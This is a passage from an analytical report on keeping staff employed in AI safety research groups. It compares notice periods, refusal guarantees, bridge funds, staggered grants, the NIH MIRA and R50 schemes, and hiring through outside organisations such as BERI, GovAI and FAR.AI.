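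A **research scientist** is the easiest of the three to justify hiring on a long contract, because the case depends least on when powerful AI arrives. Someone who already knows the group's tools can produce results within months. If that person leaves a one-year job in 2028, the group might spend half a year finding a replacement and longer training them, and if powerful AI is close, the group may not have time to make up the delay. A long contract also helps if powerful AI is further off, because the group keeps someone whose knowledge grows with each project.

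The main risk is that AI takes over the work the scientist was hired to do. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap, and expected AI companies to want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents. A research scientist who builds software tools in 2027 might be checking the work of such agents by 2029. Five years of salary could then be mostly wasted if it were tied to the original tools, but would still be useful if the scientist could change projects.

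## What would make these jobs more stable?

The cheapest way to make these jobs more stable is to tell staff sooner whether their funding will continue, since people start to leave while they wait for a decision. Funders can also promise to keep paying staff for a final period if they decline to renew a grant, and universities can cover short gaps in funding or back some salaries themselves. The best-documented attempt is the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), a US medical research grant that gave labs somewhat less money over a longer period. Its evaluations measure how often labs keep their funding and how much they publish, but not how long their staff stay.

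### Giving staff a year's notice

A funder can decide on renewal at least a year before the grant ends, so that if it refuses, staff have time to find other jobs and the PI has time to find another funder. This costs the funder nothing extra, but it has less completed work to judge. If the funder takes two months to decide, a PI on a two-year grant would have to apply after ten months, with few results to show. On a four-year grant, the PI could apply after 34 months, so early decisions work much better with longer grants. Open Philanthropy came fairly close to a year's notice when it renewed CHAI's first grant seven months early.

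With a rolling grant, the funder makes the early decision every year. For example, it might start with three years of money and then decide each year whether to add another. The group always has between two and three years left, so it can offer a new postdoc a two-year contract at any time. If the funder stops adding years, staff have two years' notice. For the example group's soft-money salaries, the funder would pay $1,977,000 at the start and $659,000 a year after that. The main drawback is the yearly review, which would burden a funder as short of staff as Coefficient Giving.

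If a funder decides not to renew a grant, a final grant pays for the group to wind down. Postdocs can use the time to publish their results, and the research scientist can document the group's software. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did something similar by giving scientists who failed a review about two more years of funding. With a final grant, a funder can wait for all the results before deciding whether to renew, but it has to pay for the notice period. No AI safety funder appears to offer universities rolling or final grants as a standard option.

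### What a guarantee would cost

A funder could promise to pay 12 months' payroll, about $900,000 for the example group, whenever it refuses to renew a grant. If it refuses one renewal in five, the promise will cost it an average of $180,000 per renewal decision (0.2 × $900,000). The promise gives staff a reason to stay before every decision, even though the funder pays only when it refuses.

The guarantee doesn't have to cover everyone, because the university already pays the professor's academic-year salary and the department can often find teaching work for the students.

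| Chance of refusal | Whole payroll ($900,000) | Soft-money payroll ($659,000) | Research scientist and two postdocs ($364,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 | $66,000 | $36,000 |
| 20% | $180,000 | $132,000 | $73,000 |
| 40% | $360,000 | $264,000 | $146,000 |

Losing staff is expensive too. If a replacement gets half as much done in the first year as the person who left, the group loses work worth six months' pay. That loss comes to $78,000 for the research scientist and $52,000 for each postdoc, or $182,000 for all three. The whole-payroll guarantee costs almost the same, so it would pay for itself only if it stopped all three from leaving at every renewal, which is unlikely.

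A guarantee for just those three people has a lower threshold. It breaks even when

fall in each person's chance of leaving = chance of refusal × months guaranteed ÷ months of pay lost per departure.

With a 20% chance of refusal and six months lost when someone leaves, a 12-month guarantee has to reduce the chance of leaving by 40 percentage points to break even, which is still a lot to expect. A six-month guarantee would need a reduction of only 20 points, and would be long enough for the four-month job search in the earlier example. Staff would also keep working during those six months. If their work is worth half of what it costs, the required reduction falls to 10 points, and the net cost to about $18,000 per decision.

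The guarantee is easiest to justify for the research scientist. If the group has to replace the only person who can run its software, it might lose a full year's work instead of six months. A postdoc is likely to leave within a few years, so a guarantee mostly delays the departure.

Funders have two objections to such promises. One is that a guarantee protects weak work. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a model in which applicants can put effort into improving their proposals. In the model, a funder that wants only exceptional applicants does best to set the bar so high that it rejects some people it would have been happy to fund, because applicants then work harder to clear it. A payment after refusal makes failure less damaging to applicants, so it could weaken this effect.

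But a funder can offer the guarantee without lowering its standards for renewal. If the money goes only to the research scientist and postdocs, the PI who writes the proposal still loses the grant if it isn't renewed, and so has almost as much reason to write a good proposal. Some fear of failure is also harmful, since it pushes researchers towards familiar methods. A guarantee of several years is more likely to protect weak work than one of six months.

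Guarantees also tie up money, but a shared reserve would reduce the amount. A funder that supports 50 groups on two-year grants makes about 25 renewal decisions a year. Setting aside $364,000 for every group up for renewal would take $9.1 million. At a 20% refusal rate, the funder should expect five refusals a year, costing $1.8 million, and would refuse more than nine groups in fewer than 2% of years. A shared reserve of $3.3 million, which covers nine refusals, would therefore nearly always be enough. It could fall short if the funder abandoned a whole research area and refused many groups at once, which is when staff would need the guarantee most.

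A large enough commitment reduces the number of other grants a funder can award. The number of researchers winning NIH's R01 grants fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in fiscal 2025, according to the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders acknowledged that paying multi-year grants up front had probably contributed to the fall among early-career researchers. A guarantee ties up much less money, because the funder sets aside a few months' pay for some groups rather than several years' pay for all of them.

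### Bridge funds, reserves and staggered grants

A university bridge fund pays staff while a group waits for its next grant. In the earlier example of a six-month gap, keeping the research scientist and both postdocs costs $182,000. If a federal award then arrives, the university can generally charge it about $91,000 for the last 90 days of the gap, which leaves that much less in the new grant. If the award has an 80% chance of arriving, the university's expected cost is 0.8 × $91,000 + 0.2 × $182,000, or about $109,000.

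The university has to offer bridge funding before it sends dismissal notices, which in the example means by 1 July, two months before the old grant runs out. If a bridge fund considers applications only after a grant has ended, some of the staff will already have left. Nobody appears to have measured how many people bridge funds keep in their jobs. The indirect evidence is encouraging, because NIH renewals that were only one to three months late did lasting harm, and a gap that short is fairly cheap to cover.

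A group can also build its own reserve, usually from gifts. If the example group saved an amount equal to 10% of its soft-money payroll each year, it would need five years to save the $330,000 that covers six months of that payroll. The saved money pays for no research in the meantime. That delay matters more if AI may soon overtake the group's work, so a donor might do better to give the whole reserve at once.

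Staggered end dates limit how much funding a group can lose at one time. A group with a single three-year grant and an 80% chance of renewal has a 20% chance of losing all its funding when the grant ends. If the group instead has three equal grants from different funders, with one ending each year, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing all three in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. However, the chance of at least one refusal over the three years rises to 49%, and the PI has to write three renewal proposals instead of one.

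Medical labs with several R01s kept nearly all their people employed when one renewal was late, which is good evidence for having more than one grant. But few researchers keep several grants from the same agency. NIGMS (2024), the part of NIH that funds basic biomedical research, found that only about 16% of its R01 holders had more than one of its R01s in fiscal 2014. Two years later, 40% of those with more than one still had at least two, and by the ninth year only 8% did. These figures leave out people who moved to MIRA. An AI safety group that wants staggered grants will probably have to combine philanthropic, federal and university money.

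### The MIRA award

MIRA is NIGMS's alternative to the R01. It replaces a researcher's separate NIGMS grants with a single five-year award for the lab's whole programme, whereas most of the institute's R01s last four years. Holders can change direction without asking permission. In return, they must spend at least 51% of their research time on the MIRA and can't seek other NIGMS grants, as the Good Science Project notes.

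At first, greater stability came with a smaller budget. Researchers who had received more than $400,000 a year from NIGMS took an average cut of 12%. For the example group, 12% of the soft-money payroll is $79,000 a year, roughly the cost of one PhD student.

In the first round of MIRA grants, 710 researchers were eligible, 179 applied and at least 115 received offers, according to *Mixed feelings about MIRA*, a Genes to Genomes report of comments from members of the Genetics Society of America. Some who commented faced cuts of 20% or more, and one planned to lay off two people. Several accepted only because their old grants would have run out before they could win new ones. The people who chose to comment may have been unusually unhappy, but their experience shows that switching to steadier funding can itself lead to job losses.

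The main benefit comes at renewal. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) compares the success rates of the first MIRA renewals with those of R01 renewals in the same year.

| Applicants for renewal, fiscal 2021 | MIRA | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers renewing their first major grant | 72% | 33% |
| Established researchers | 94% | 48% |
| All | 86% | 45% |

The established researchers in the MIRA column came from the first two years of the scheme, which were open only to people who already had two R01s or one large one, so they might have done well under any system. But the gap lasted as the scheme grew. *NIGMS Council Discusses Funding Successes and Forthcoming Challenges* (Seger, 2024) reports MIRA renewal rates of at least 78% over three years, compared with 44% or less for R01s.

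In *Planning for Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) Renewals* (2019), NIGMS director Jon Lorsch promised a higher success rate for MIRA renewals than for R01 renewals. If an application was good but weaker than expected, the institute could renew the grant for five years with a smaller budget. It might also give bridge funding to some of the applicants it turned down. But only a handful of the 2021 renewals came with a budget cut of more than 1%, and the median budget rose by 3%.

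These rates suggest that one reliable grant can be safer than two unreliable ones. If a lab has two R01s, each with a 45% chance of renewal, it has a 30% chance of losing both (0.55 × 0.55). A lab with one MIRA has a 14% chance of losing it at the 2021 renewal rate, or 22% at the lower rate of 78%. This assumes the two R01 decisions are independent and ignores second attempts. It also depends on NIGMS continuing to favour MIRA holders, who have given up their other grants from the institute.

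An early evaluation found that established MIRA holders published more papers a year than similar R01 holders. Early-career holders from the first rounds did too, but those from later rounds had published at about the same rate as their R01 peers. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH (Robinson-Hamm, 2022, *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*). Reviewers may have picked researchers who would have published more anyway, and matching them with similar R01 holders can't fully rule this out.

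Another NIH scheme suggests that extra time helps new professors keep their labs going. The National Cancer Institute gives some early-career researchers two years on top of a typical five-year R01. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of doctors who do research, credits the extension with a nearly 40% increase in the share who won a second R01. Without a second grant, a new professor often can't renew anyone's contract.

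Only 27% of eligible established researchers applied for MIRA in its first three years. By 2025 it funded more than 70% of NIGMS researchers with an R01 or similar grant, according to Randolph (2026), in *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*. The terms had improved by then, since the median MIRA budget was larger than the median R01 budget. NIGMS had also become unlikely to give anyone a second R01, so the growth doesn't purely reflect researchers' preferences.

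An AI safety funder could copy the arrangement without hiring more staff. It would fund proven groups for five years to run a whole research programme, expect to renew about four in five, and reduce a weaker group's budget before ending its funding. A group that lost 20% of its soft money would be $132,000 a year short. It might lose one postdoc and some summer pay, but everyone else would keep their jobs.

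### Pay that belongs to the researcher

MIRA makes the PI's funding steadier, but the PI still decides whom to keep. A personal fellowship gives a researcher some protection from that decision. Many fellows can take their funding to another group if their supervisor leaves or loses a grant.

The National Cancer Institute's Pathway to Independence Award supports postdocs moving into their first independent posts. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the award helped its holders make the move and win later grants. But reviewers choose the strongest applicants, so the award probably explains only part of their success.

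A fellowship is only as secure as its funder. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* describes a postdoc at Emory University who lost her salary when NIH ended the programme that funded her fellowship. In *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, a survey of people with personal NIH career awards, 39% of those who had not yet applied for an R01 said they were less likely to do so than a year earlier.

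The National Cancer Institute (NCI) has paid experienced staff scientists directly since 2016 through its Research Specialist Award (R50). Unlike most fellowships, the R50 is for people who aren't seeking to become professors. Under NIH's *NCI Research Specialist (Laboratory-based Scientist) Award (R50 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)* (2022), the award covers up to five years of the scientist's salary for work on NCI-funded research, plus up to $2,500 a year for travel. The scientist, not the head of the lab, is the principal investigator. If the lab closes, the scientist can ask NCI for permission to take the award elsewhere.

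The R50 still depends on other people's grants. Applicants must have worked on the lab head's NCI-funded research for at least two years, and the lab head must have at least a year of NCI funding left when the award begins. Applicants also can't have sought their own independent grants in the past five years. The award therefore protects scientists already in well-funded labs and doesn't help those whose labs have just lost their funding.

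The R50 program is also small. Singer, in *The R50 Research Specialist Award*, counted just over 50 holders about two years after the launch, and NIH's *NCI Research Specialist Award for Core and Laboratory-based Scientists* (2026) forecasts 18 new awards, starting in July 2027. Nobody appears to have published a formal evaluation. NCI offers testimonials, which are bound to be favourable, though some are informative. Elizabeth Bartom of Northwestern University used her independence to build a computing system that many scientists at the university now use, although the labs around her mostly wanted quick answers to specific questions. AI safety groups need similar shared tools, but a PI with a two-year grant has little reason to pay for them.

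An AI safety version that funded 18 research scientists at the example group's $156,000 a year each would cost $2.8 million a year, or $14 million over five years, before indirect costs. The five-year total is under 2% of what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects to commit in 2026 alone.

Universities could themselves back research scientists. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* recommended more staff scientists and fewer trainees, but warned that staff scientist posts often lack stability. It proposed that NIH pay the extra cost of replacing a trainee with a staff scientist. In its example group, replacing a postdoc with a research scientist would cost an extra $52,000 a year.

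Guaranteeing half of one research scientist's salary would cost a university $78,000 every year, whether or not the group had grants. Sharing the risk across a department costs less. If ten research scientists each lack grant money for one year in ten, the department has to cover an average of one salary a year, or $15,600 per scientist. It could also move people between groups. But when a federal agency cuts its awards, as NSF did in 2026, many groups can run short of money at the same time, and the department would need much more than the average.

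Some universities already share the cost of professors in this way. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025) describes posts that Stanford's AI institute funds jointly with one of the university's schools, and a five-year fellowship for a researcher in psychology and AI. The institute's largest project grants offer staff less security. They pay up to $500,000 in the first year, and teams may receive up to $2 million more over the next two years, so a postdoc hired at the start can't count on a second year.

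### Employment outside the university

A research group can also have an outside organization employ its staff. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017, buys equipment and hires people for university research groups for free. It has provided more than $6 million of support to projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Nearly everyone it hires works inside a particular research group.

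CHAI was one of the first groups to hire through BERI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the funder gave BERI $403,890 in 2017, partly to hire contractors and part-time staff for the centre. It later gave $250,000 for machine-learning engineers, whom BERI could hire temporarily or permanently. If an engineer cost as much as a research scientist, that would pay for one engineer for about 19 months. BERI can offer an open-ended contract that a university might refuse, but it would need more funding to keep the engineer after the grant ran out.

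The clearest benefit of BERI's help is speed. In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it had helped, and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their own effort. People who receive a free service have reason to praise it, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The survey also didn't cover how long BERI's staff keep their jobs. One respondent had lost access to BERI's help after leaving an organisation. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. People on its payroll therefore depend on some of the same donors as the university groups they work in.

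The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford in 2021, after its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his position there. Its leaders had already considered making it a nonprofit, which would have much lower administrative costs and more room to expand. Most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

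GovAI needed some help to make the move. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, temporarily handled GovAI's money, and Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds supported the new organisation. GovAI stayed in the same building as its former institute and began hiring. When Oxford closed the institute three years later, the decision did not threaten GovAI's jobs.

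Independence from a university also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. One reader of GovAI's announcement asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies fairly if an employee of one of them helped to lead it. GovAI replied that staff would step back from decisions in which they had a conflict, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become an adviser and Ben Garfinkel was running the organisation. A new nonprofit can't rely on a university's rules for such conflicts, so it has to write its own and persuade outsiders to trust them.

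New institutes with large grants can offer more stable jobs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to offer "competitive, long-term positions". It also argues that having several funders will help the institute survive changes in any one of them. But if each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, 30 of them would use up the money in two years, even without counting FAR.AI's events and fellowships, so long-term positions there still depend on the next round of fundraising.

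Pay is usually better outside universities, and a nonprofit doesn't need a university's permission to match an outside offer. It can also issue a contract as soon as it has the money.

Moving from a university to an independent institute mainly disadvantages students and senior professors. An independent institute can't award PhDs. FAR.AI plans to support more than 20 fellows a year, but a fellowship doesn't offer a student several years of nearly certain funding and a degree. An institute that depends on donations also can't easily match tenure, which lets a professor criticise a donor or an AI company without risking their salary. Research scientists give up less by moving, since few have tenure or supervise their own students.

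Some institutes send money back to universities. FAR.AI runs a grant programme for academics and independent researchers, with projects at Berkeley, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich, among others. This lets a professor keep students while dealing with a specialist funder. However, the programme can consider only researchers nominated by established experts, according to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's description of it. The money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, so if that funder cut its AI safety budget, a professor could lose both direct grants and grants through FAR.AI.
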